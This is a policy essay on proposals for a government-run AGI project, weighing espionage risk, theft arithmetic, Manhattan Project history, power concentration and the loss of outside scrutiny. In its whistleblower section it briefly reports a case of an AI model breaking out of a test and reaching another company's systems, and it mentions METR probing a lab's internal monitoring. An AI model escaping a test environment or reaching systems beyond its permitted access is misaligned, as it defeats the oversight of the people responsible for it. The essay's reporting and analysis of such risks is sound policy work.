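Clearances, contracts and export rules give the US government a good deal of influence over labs it does not own. Some people want it to go further and run, or at least control, the work that leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. The version of their case that starts from foreign spying has five steps:

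1. AGI will decide the balance of power between states.
2. Rival states will therefore try to steal or sabotage it.
3. Only security as good as a state's own can stop them.
4. Only the state can supply that security.
5. So the state must run or control the work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made his fullest case for a government-run AGI project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. A few months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for one in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The top recommendation of the report's 32 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI studied how such a project might succeed or fail.

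| Step | Aschenbrenner | USCC | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI decides the balance of power | A lead of months could decide a war | Whoever leads in key technologies tips the balance | The winner's advantage may be permanent |
| Rivals will try to steal it | Chinese spies will make the weights their top target | Not in the recommendation | China will steal the model and sabotage the original |
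| Only state-grade security works | An unnamed expert's estimate | Not in the recommendation | Interviews with former soldiers and spies |
| Only the state can supply it | Vetting, prison for leakers, the NSA's expertise | Not in the recommendation | Secret knowledge of attacks, and the power to strike back |
| What the state should do | Lead a joint venture or something like it | Fund companies through long contracts | Supervise a public-private partnership |

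The USCC wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies for several years at a time, and to give their supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. It based its case instead on the race with China. But its own summary put the United States ahead in advanced chips, cloud computing and AI models. The summary also described Chinese efforts to build "advanced AI models", which falls well short of showing that China was racing to build AGI.

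Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is a reasonable warning against complacency, but a weaker reason for a very expensive project, because no evidence about China could count against it.

Aschenbrenner argues for a government project because of the risk of theft, as do Harris and Harris. *Situational Awareness* describes a worst case in which China steals a model able to automate AI research just before American labs put it to full use. China could then catch up at once, even if it had been years behind. Aschenbrenner's evidence that companies cannot prevent this is thin, because it comes from an unnamed security expert whose reasoning nobody else can check. The expert told him that China would probably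 get the weights if it made them its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that pushing the risk below 10% would take "more or less, a government project".

Harris and Harris have better evidence that the state knows things companies don't. They toured a large data centre with former special forces operators, who described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. But one of the operators said that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. So the visit shows that data centres need advice from people who know how states attack them, which the company could take while still running the site itself.

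### Three arrangements under one name

"Manhattan Project" is a confusing label, because people use it for arrangements that give the state very different amounts of power.

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who decides what to train | Who guards the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The state | The state | The state |
| Public-private partnership | Depends on the contract | Companies and officials together | Both |
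| Private lab under state security | The company | The company, within the law | The company, to a standard the state sets and helps it meet |

When Axios asked what the project would involve, Kuiken said that it would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the original Manhattan Project also relied on contracts. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. But the Army controlled the sites and decided what they were for, so the use of contracts doesn't show how much control the AI companies would keep.

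Aschenbrenner thinks the military might put researchers on its payroll, but he doesn't expect it to. He imagines an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He notes that private companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a finished one. By that standard, private companies would have an unusually large role in his project.

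Harris and Harris prefer a partnership under the Energy Department, which already runs supercomputers and protects nuclear secrets. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, some of them in government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving work day to day. The department would therefore oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command, and leave the research to the labs.

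Money is another reason for a partnership. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris propose letting investors keep paying for more capable models and earn a return on any that the project judges safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Because investors would profit only from models judged safe, they would press the project to approve them, a problem that Harris and Harris don't address.

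### From guarding the work to running it

If the first four steps are all correct, the state must protect the work, but it doesn't follow that the state must run it. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations, for example. The federal regulator makes them keep armed guards and stages mock attacks to test the guards, but it doesn't take over the companies or decide what happens to the electricity.

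The government could give private labs most of what Aschenbrenner thinks only it can provide. The NSA can test a private lab's network by attacking it, officials can help vet its staff, and soldiers could guard its data centre if the threat became serious enough. Congress could make leaking the lab's secrets a crime punishable by prison. Like Nevo, he argues in *Situational Awareness* that competition stops labs from paying for enough security on their own. That is a good argument for binding every lab to the same rule, which could be done while keeping the labs separate.

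The claim that only the state can supply the security is doubtful too. Aschenbrenner himself points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks private firms could keep secrets that well against ordinary industrial spying, but not against China's full effort. He also lists a failure of government security, in which foreign hackers stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Harris and Harris recommend private background checks over official clearances because they say the official ones take far too long.

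Harris and Harris's strongest example of something a company can't do alone is securing the supply chain. One Taiwanese firm makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep working when it is switched off. Anyone who tampered with them would have a way into many data centres. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from mine to installation. No lab could afford that. A government could move towards it through subsidies and guaranteed purchases, without running a lab.

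They also insist that defence won't work without attack, and want the project to have, from its first day, a team that hunts spies and disrupts rival states' AI projects. A private company could not legally do this. But the intelligence agencies can disrupt foreign hackers without running the labs those hackers target.

The best reply is that protection turns into control even if no one intends it. If officials decide who may enter the building and how much data may leave it, they can stop a project by being slow to approve requests. The company may own its model weights and still need permission for everything important it does with them.

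Aschenbrenner also has a reason for state control that does not depend on spying. He imagines a lab that must decide whether to delay its next training run by three months, when its safety tests are ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has just stolen the weights. He doesn't want a start-up's chief executive to decide, and many people who dislike the rest of his argument would agree. But this objection would apply equally if the lab's security were perfect, so it can't support his suggestion that security alone is nearly enough to justify the project. And if the worry is a few momentous decisions, Congress could give the government power over those and leave the rest alone.

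### Four labs or one

A merger might still make theft less likely by leaving fewer targets. Suppose that four labs each have a 20% chance of theft in a given year and that the chances are independent. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, so the chance of theft from at least one is 59%. If the state merged them into one project and guarded it well enough to cut the risk to 10%, the country would seem much safer.

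This assumes that the thieves don't respond to the merger. A rival that had divided its spies and hackers among four labs could send them all to one place. If each quarter of that effort had an independent 10% chance of success, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34%. If the announcement of a national project led the rival to double its effort, the risk would be 57%, almost as high as before the merger.

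| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Four labs, 20% each | 59% |
| One guarded project, 10% | 10% |
| One guarded project that takes the attacks once aimed at four | 34% |
| The same project, with twice as many attacks | 57% |
| One guarded project at 10%, plus two companies that know the same secrets, 20% each | 42% |
| Four separate labs with state-grade guards, 10% each | 34% |

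The security gain also shrinks if companies outside the project hold the same secrets. The project's methods would come from the labs, and if two outside companies still used those methods in commercial products, a thief could steal them from either company instead.

A comparison of the last row with the third shows that if attackers move their whole effort to the merged project, guarding the four labs where they are works exactly as well as merging them. In that case, the improvement comes entirely from the better guards.

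The first row may exaggerate the danger of having four labs, because their risks aren't fully independent. The labs buy chips from the same suppliers and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. If every flaw that exposed one lab exposed all four, the chance of a theft would be 20%. The table also treats every theft as a complete loss. If each lab held different secrets of equal value, four labs that each had a 20% chance of theft would lose a fifth of the total in an average year, and one project with a 10% chance would lose a tenth. That improvement is much smaller than the fall from 59% to 10%, and a theft from the single project would take everything at once.

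The best security argument for a merger is scarcity. Teams studying whether existing data centres could meet the highest security standard told Harris and Harris that they probably can't, so each lab would need a new one. There may be enough skilled guards, engineers and secure hardware for one site but not for four. If so, one very secure project could easily be better than four with mediocre security.

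Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They found it unclear whether merging Western AGI projects would improve security, because a merged project would give attackers fewer ways in but attract more determined ones.

### What Soviet spies got from the Manhattan Project

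The original Manhattan Project is the obvious test of whether a state can keep such a secret. The Soviet Union got the design of the plutonium bomb even though the Army guarded the sites, read the staff's mail and divided the work so that most people did not know what they were making.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the implosion bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, independently described the same method. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of parts. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

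Army security had some success. In 1944, agents in Chicago saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meet a Soviet spy, and the Army called Hiskey up for service and posted him to the far north. But Army security caught none of the known spies at Los Alamos during the war. Decoded Soviet messages led investigators to one of them, Fuchs, four years after the war ended.

The sum above doesn't count the value to the Soviet Union of stealing the same secret twice. Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information, and they could check what Fuchs told them against what Hall told them.

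At Los Alamos, gathering the project's best people in one place also led to a dispute over how freely they should share information. Oppenheimer, the director, held regular meetings where scientists could discuss problems outside their own work, because he thought the bomb would take longer without these meetings. The Army's leaders disliked this. Both sides had good reasons, and a merged AI project would have the same dispute, with the secrets of several companies at risk.

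The Manhattan Project's security record is evidence against the idea that state control is enough to keep out spies. It can't show that private companies would have done better, since none was building a bomb. The Army was also hiring in a hurry, during a war in which the Soviet Union was an ally.

Theft is a worse threat to AI labs than it was to the bomb project in one respect, because a spy can take the finished product, the model's weights. Soviet agents obtained knowledge and, from Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, tiny samples of uranium. They never stole a bomb, and the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole only a lab's algorithmic secrets would also have a lot left to build. Guards and fences did keep the bombs safe, so the history is more encouraging about protecting weights than about protecting methods.

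### A few people in charge

Harris and Harris, who examine how to make a state project work, also describe how it could go wrong. If the project succeeds, they write, a handful of people will control the most powerful technology ever made. A political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Security makes this worse by limiting how many people know what the project is doing and can object to it.

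Aschenbrenner replies that private labs are more dangerous. He thinks the head of a lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he observes that democracies don't restrain their armies by giving companies nuclear weapons too. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for a long time. He says the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders.

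This is a strong reply, but he weakens it in a footnote, where he says a chief executive could seize power without help from the lab's employees because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a government. Officers who refuse an illegal order can stop a president only if the president needs them, and a president with a loyal superintelligence might not.

Harris and Harris suggest that several people should have to approve major decisions and that overseers should talk to researchers without going through managers. The project would also need rules for stopping the work if its security or its control of the AI failed. They borrow from nuclear command, which combines approval by more than one person with some authority delegated in advance for emergencies. They admit that nobody has designed oversight for anything like this, and they don't specify how many approvals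 a decision should need.

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With several labs, the others can expose or outcompete one that misbehaves, and the government can regulate them all without being in the business itself. This gives some protection, but not much. If the state owned the lab, no outside company could refuse the Pentagon's terms as Anthropic did, but OpenAI quickly took Anthropic's place. And if one lab gets far enough ahead, its competitors can't restrain it.

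### Speed, and how China might respond

A single project might make AI development safer by ending the race between American companies. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to give up some of its lead to work on safety. A lab with a competitor two months behind would lose its lead if it stopped for three months, but a project with no domestic competitor might stop for a year if China were two years behind.

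Even if a government-run project could stop, it might not. The USCC wanted a programme "dedicated to racing", and its director would presumably have to win to keep the job. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. He did not address whether the system would obey its owner. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said complacency would concern him more.

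Harris and Harris take the danger more seriously. They think that if superintelligence seemed likely to be uncontrollable, better intelligence on Chinese AI might give the United States the option of not building it.

A law could also slow the competition between American labs without merging them. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei suggested that a law could require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. If the pause applied to every American lab, none would fall behind the others by pausing. But it wouldn't bind China, so supporters of a state project will say it isn't enough.

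China might respond to an American project by trying to wreck it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would do nothing while another made a bid for permanent dominance, so a Manhattan Project for AI would invite sabotage. A large, isolated data centre full of the country's best chips would also be easy to find.

Harris and Harris accept much of this. They expect each side to disrupt the other's projects, and they want the United States to delay China's. They respond to the charge of escalation by arguing that private labs provoke China too, since anyone who claims to be building a superweapon should expect a reaction. They cite a state bank's plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI, announced within days of Stargate, OpenAI's private data-centre venture, as evidence that China is already moving. They value the plan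 at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. It is worth about half that at ordinary exchange rates, which give the better figure for chips bought abroad.

Supporters of a government-run AGI project are right that China could feel threatened without one. But China can reassure itself that a private company mostly wants customers. It can't do that if the US government announces a programme to win the AGI race and also attacks Chinese labs.

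Soviet history suggests that timing also matters. Stalin had intelligence about the American bomb from early in the war, but his own programme stayed fairly small until August 1945, when Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked. He then gave the programme almost unlimited priority. A quiet AGI project might provoke little response from rivals until it succeeded, though keeping it quiet would mean hiding hundreds of billions of dollars in spending and some of the world's best-known researchers.

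### Whose security?

A deeper objection is that the argument wrongly puts protecting the nation ahead of protecting humanity. In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears argued that great powers often fail to act on dangers that threaten everyone because each power treats the danger as a contest with its rivals, and this focus on national security leaves little room for protecting humanity as a whole.

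Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) argues that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the situation it claims to describe. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that a government project is coming, whether anyone likes it or not. If officials believe him, they are more likely to start one and less likely to spend time on a treaty. Chinese officials who read the essay may draw the same conclusion.

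The early atomic age fits Sears's claim quite well. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused to give up its own programme first, and both countries went on to build enormous arsenals. But they later agreed to ban most nuclear tests, limit the spread of nuclear weapons and outlaw biological ones, while still seeing each other as enemies. Those agreements have weaknesses (the Soviet Union secretly kept making biological weapons), and most came after the worst of the arms race, but they show that a national view of security can leave some room for a shared one.

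Aschenbrenner proposes involving other countries in two ways. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join the project, on the model of the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the allies would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would agree not to build superintelligence themselves.

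His offer is more generous than his critics sometimes acknowledge, but it depends on every other country trusting the winner to keep a promise they could not enforce. The Quebec Agreement is also an awkward precedent for an argument about spies, because it opened the way for the British team that included the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. The Americans had relied on British assurances about him.

Other designs start from shared control. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested borrowing from Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, so the United States led it, but the others had real influence. That might suit allies who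 want more than a promise, but China seems unlikely to join as a junior member.

Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia on AI seriously. These professionals know a lot about broken promises, but their job is to prepare for rivals, and diplomats might have been less unanimous. Harris and Harris do want the project to develop ways to verify an agreement without trust, such as chips that report how their owners use them, but they think these are years away.

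### Nationalization for other reasons

Some people want the state to take over the labs for reasons that have little to do with spies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, much as Aschenbrenner does, but he wants to take it away from American "oligarchs". He worries about readers' jobs and freedom as well as their lives.

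The two camps could easily support the same bill but disagree about what it should do. Aschenbrenner might be satisfied with a closed site that private contractors run for the Pentagon, but the owners Ackerman objects to could still profit from it. Ackerman would prefer a public body that answered to voters and explained its decisions, but that body would reveal information that a security officer would rather keep secret. Objections to one camp's case usually don't apply to the other's, so proof that China has never stolen from a lab, for example, would not weaken Ackerman's.

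A third group wants the public to share in the profits. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not get involved. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Trump said "I might" when asked again in an interview with *Time*.

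The model for the government's taking a stake in an AI lab is its 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which came without a board seat. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in September. But a shareholder with 5% and no director can't choose what a lab trains or who guards it, so the stake would achieve nothing that either Aschenbrenner or Ackerman wants. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

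Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every big change in technology leads to demands for central management or state ownership, in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. He is right that such demands are old, but that doesn't show that this one is wrong. Few people regret that the US government kept control of nuclear weapons.

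One can also want tough public control without public ownership. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, calls for licences, independent safety tests and legal liability before AI companies sell shares to the public. It opposes both "militarized" and unregulated AI, and so presumably opposes Aschenbrenner's project as much as the present system.

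### What governments have done so far

As far as the public knows, no government had taken over a leading lab or started a Manhattan Project for AGI by early December 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Philipp Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's predictions with events up to 21 May. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, unlike most of the political ones. The labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. The US government had not used the Defense Production Act to create an AGI project, and it had loosened export controls.

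That doesn't yet prove Aschenbrenner wrong, because he expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028. But he also expected the government to act once AI became frightening enough. The labs' own leaders have since become frightened enough to ask for limits, and Washington has mostly responded with voluntary schemes.

Most of what the government has done, including the June orders, amounts to a loose version of private labs under state security. In September, several of the companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The Super Intelligence Force doesn't run a lab. The government came closest to commandeering one when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but he did not carry out the threat.

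The United States has one large state AI programme that officials compare to the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to build AI for scientific research. Harris and Harris would choose the same department to run a government AGI project, and the mission could teach officials how to run bigger AI projects. But it aims to speed up science, and private companies still build the leading general models.

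China has tightened its control over private labs without buying them, and a state with that much control has little need to own them. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local officials called recruiters who tried to hire its staff, and that potential investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first.

American officials have no such informal power, but on 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress let the government block the training or release of a model, Ya Libnan reported. That would give officials more say over what a lab builds than a 5% shareholding would, and the company would keep its weights and staff. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", because big labs could afford to comply and start-ups couldn't. Britain's prime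 minister, Andy Burnham, had called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. By 2 December neither idea had become law.

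## How hardening narrows outside scrutiny

The guards, isolated networks and need-to-know rules that keep spies out of a lab also keep out everyone else without permission, including people with legitimate reasons to look inside. They usually prevent outside scrutiny, meaning checks by researchers, auditors, journalists, courts, legislators and others whom the lab does not control. Some of these groups have lost much more access than others, often for reasons other than fear of spying.

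### Publication

Outsiders used to learn a lot about leading models from the labs' own papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described the mix of text it learned from. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the hardware, the computing power and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position.

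A group led by Stanford researchers scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The group changed some of its questions between the two years, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Compartmentation would prevent publication, since a lab can't publish a method it hides from most of its own staff. But the labs had stopped publishing their most valuable methods before most of the current security push began, so for those methods hardening mainly makes the secrecy harder to reverse. Hardening could do more damage to safety research, which labs still publish. If a researcher can take only a short summary out of a secure enclave, outsiders won't have the data they need to repeat her experiment.

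### When the NSA asked cryptographers to hold back

The US government has tried before to restrain researchers it did not employ. In the 1970s, academics at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere began publishing strong encryption methods, a subject the NSA had nearly monopolized. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the professional body behind one of their conferences that cryptography papers might break the rules on exporting arms. The agency said he had acted on his own, but Stanford's lawyers took the warning seriously enough that Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself. MIT delayed mailing out copies of its paper on RSA, an encryption method still in wide use, but both groups eventually published.

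After the failed secrecy orders of 1978, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued publicly for a law that would let the agency review papers before publication and block the dangerous ones. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included an NSA lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes and would explain why if it could. A panel would consider disputes, but authors could publish regardless of its advice. George Davida, a study group member who had received one of the secrecy orders, objected even to the voluntary trial.

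Some cryptography researchers sent their papers to the NSA for review and others didn't. The NSA asked for few changes, and the field grew quickly. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists in other fields to accept similar reviews or risk harsher laws. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel found that open research accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union, and it recommended controls only in a few narrow areas.

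The NSA's fears had some basis. Criminals and hostile governments also use public encryption, and outsiders can't know how much intelligence the agency has lost. But the same methods now protect bank payments and private messages, and publishing them openly let other researchers check them for mistakes.

The professors could refuse the NSA because it did not pay them and their careers depended on publishing. An AI lab owns its researchers' work and often profits from keeping it secret. If the NSA asked a lab to hold back a paper today, the lab would probably agree, and outsiders might never learn that the paper existed. Without any new law, the agency could get from a few companies the secrecy it failed to get from universities. Academic AI researchers are still as free to refuse as Hellman was, but few can afford to train a frontier model.

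### Independent testing

Hardening most threatens outside tests of unreleased models and of a lab's internal safeguards. A site with no outside connection would make these tests difficult, and requiring testers to hold clearances would exclude most of the people who now run them. Anyone with an account could still test a model after its release.

So far, some outside testers have gained access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes two cases involving METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR later reviewed the risks from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four let it use their strongest ones. The labs allowed this voluntarily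 and could stop, but it is good evidence that tighter security has not yet shut out independent testers.

Press reports say officials told CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If they are correct, the government cut off a source of public information about these models without classifying anything.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would give the NSA a much bigger role. Developers would have to let the agency examine covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and hand over information about training and safety tests. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer said outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about most of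 them today. But the government decides who gets a clearance, so lacking one is a poor reason to exclude them permanently.

### Why outsiders can't check a classified verdict

The June 2026 order has the NSA's director judge models against a classified hacking benchmark. If the NSA decides that a new model falls below the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model is really weak at hacking, the tests were poor, the testers ran them badly, or officials wanted to help the company.

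With a public benchmark, another team could repeat the work if it had the tasks, the scoring rule, the threshold and the same version of the model. It would also need to know how much effort the testers made, such as how many attempts they allowed at each task. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), if the attempts are independent. Allowing ten attempts instead of one could therefore change the result, and an outside team that didn't know the number couldn't tell whether its own result contradicted the NSA's.

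Outsiders could check the labeling only indirectly, by running public hacking tests on released models and looking for one that scored well but was not given the label. This would work only if officials revealed which models have the label, and it would come too late to affect the release.

Secrecy also hides the political choice of how much hacking ability the public should tolerate, which testers can't settle by measuring how well a model hacks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) draws this distinction from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist should estimate the risk and leave others to decide how much is acceptable. Even during the Cold War, he proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million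 people, which anyone could dispute.

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, complain that labs have used talk of an arms race to set such limits themselves, through claims nobody can verify. The June order partly addresses this complaint by giving the decision to officials who work for an elected president, but it does not meet their demand for public deliberation. Even if the hacking tasks stay secret, the government could say in general terms how much danger it will accept.

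### Employees who speak out

Employees can see things that no outside tester would know to ask about. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

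A non-disparagement agreement protects a company's reputation but doesn't stop spies. The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 after accusing him of leaking, is more complicated. He said that he had only shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that he had angered the company by telling its board that security was inadequate. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising security concerns. If his account is right, the company used a rule against leaks to punish an employee who wanted tighter security.

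A whistleblower's rights depend heavily on who wants the secret kept.

| | Company trade secret | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a manager | Usually allowed | Only a manager with a clearance and a need to know |
| Telling the government | Immunity for a confidential report of a suspected violation of law | Approved channels, such as an inspector general |
| Telling Congress | The same immunity probably applies | The intelligence committees, by a set procedure |
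| Telling a journalist | No immunity, so the employer may sue | Possible prosecution, with up to ten years in prison per count |
| Losing access to the work | A court may order a remedy for unlawful retaliation | Courts rarely question the government's reasons |

The immunity for trade secrets comes from a 2016 federal law, and it doesn't help an employee who fears a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Most state laws have the same gap, but Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception because its law also covers reports of dangers to the public.

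California's SB 53 added protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The report must concern either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a danger involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer whose job included managing such risks, and who knew that the lab did not follow its published rules for securing weights, could report that as a transparency violation.

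An employee who holds classified information has fewer choices and faces harsher penalties. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who gave a journalist a secret report on Russian election hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison. The law makes no exception for leaks in the public interest. An employee's protections also depend on the lab's customer. One federal law protects employees of most government contractors when they report wrongdoing, but it excludes work for intelligence agencies. A separate law covers those employees and leaves enforcement largely to the executive branch. A researcher's rights could therefore change when she moves from a Commerce Department project to one for the NSA.

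Even when nothing is classified, compartmentation can weaken a whistleblower's case. To get legal protection, she usually needs a reasonable belief that something is wrong. An employee who sees only one team's results may suspect that managers are ignoring a danger but be unable to find out what other teams have told those managers.

### Whistleblower bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley, would bar employers from retaliating against staff or contractors who report certain dangers to managers, regulators or Congress. The danger would have to be "substantial and specific", but not necessarily illegal. A worker who won a case could get her job back and double her lost pay. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups backed the bill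 in a joint letter.

The bill also covers reports of security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI. Here, fear of foreign theft would increase outside scrutiny, because an employee could tell a member of Congress that a lab had weak defences. Theft is easier to discuss in Washington than an AI escaping control, which may help explain the bill's broad support.

The bill would help much less with classified information. It protects only a "lawful act" and has no clause on classified material, so an employee who gave a secret document to an uncleared official would probably not be protected. It also restrains only employers, so if a government agency raised doubts about her during vetting, the lab could move her to other work and blame the agency, even if the doubts first arose when she complained.

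Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find other gaps. An employee might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it, which would give the company an easy defence. Staff at an outside testing organisation might have no protection against the lab whose model they tested. The bill also does not clearly protect a worker's visa, a serious omission in an industry that employs many foreigners. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels had failed or the danger was serious and imminent. That would help workers who disclose trade secrets, but Congress seems unlikely to extend it to classified information.

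Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to both ban agreements that silence whistleblowers and make them unenforceable. They cite a finding by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that such agreements deter employees who don't know that courts won't enforce them. They also ask for explicit protection of shares, which make up much of the pay at many labs.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill quickly by unanimous consent. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

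### Journalists and courts

Journalists learn about labs mostly from people who work there, and some of those people are still talking. *The New York Times* revealed OpenAI's 2023 breach, and the press has been the main source on the Nvidia affair, the treatment of CAISI and the labs' own new security rules. But a programme that looks for spies will also find journalists' sources, because sources, like spies, may copy unusual files or meet outsiders without telling anyone. No one knows how many people have stopped talking to reporters for this reason, because there is no record of the stories that never appeared.

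Journalists can request government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but officials may withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. If the government moves model testing from the Commerce Department to the NSA, journalists will find it harder to get even unclassified records of the tests.

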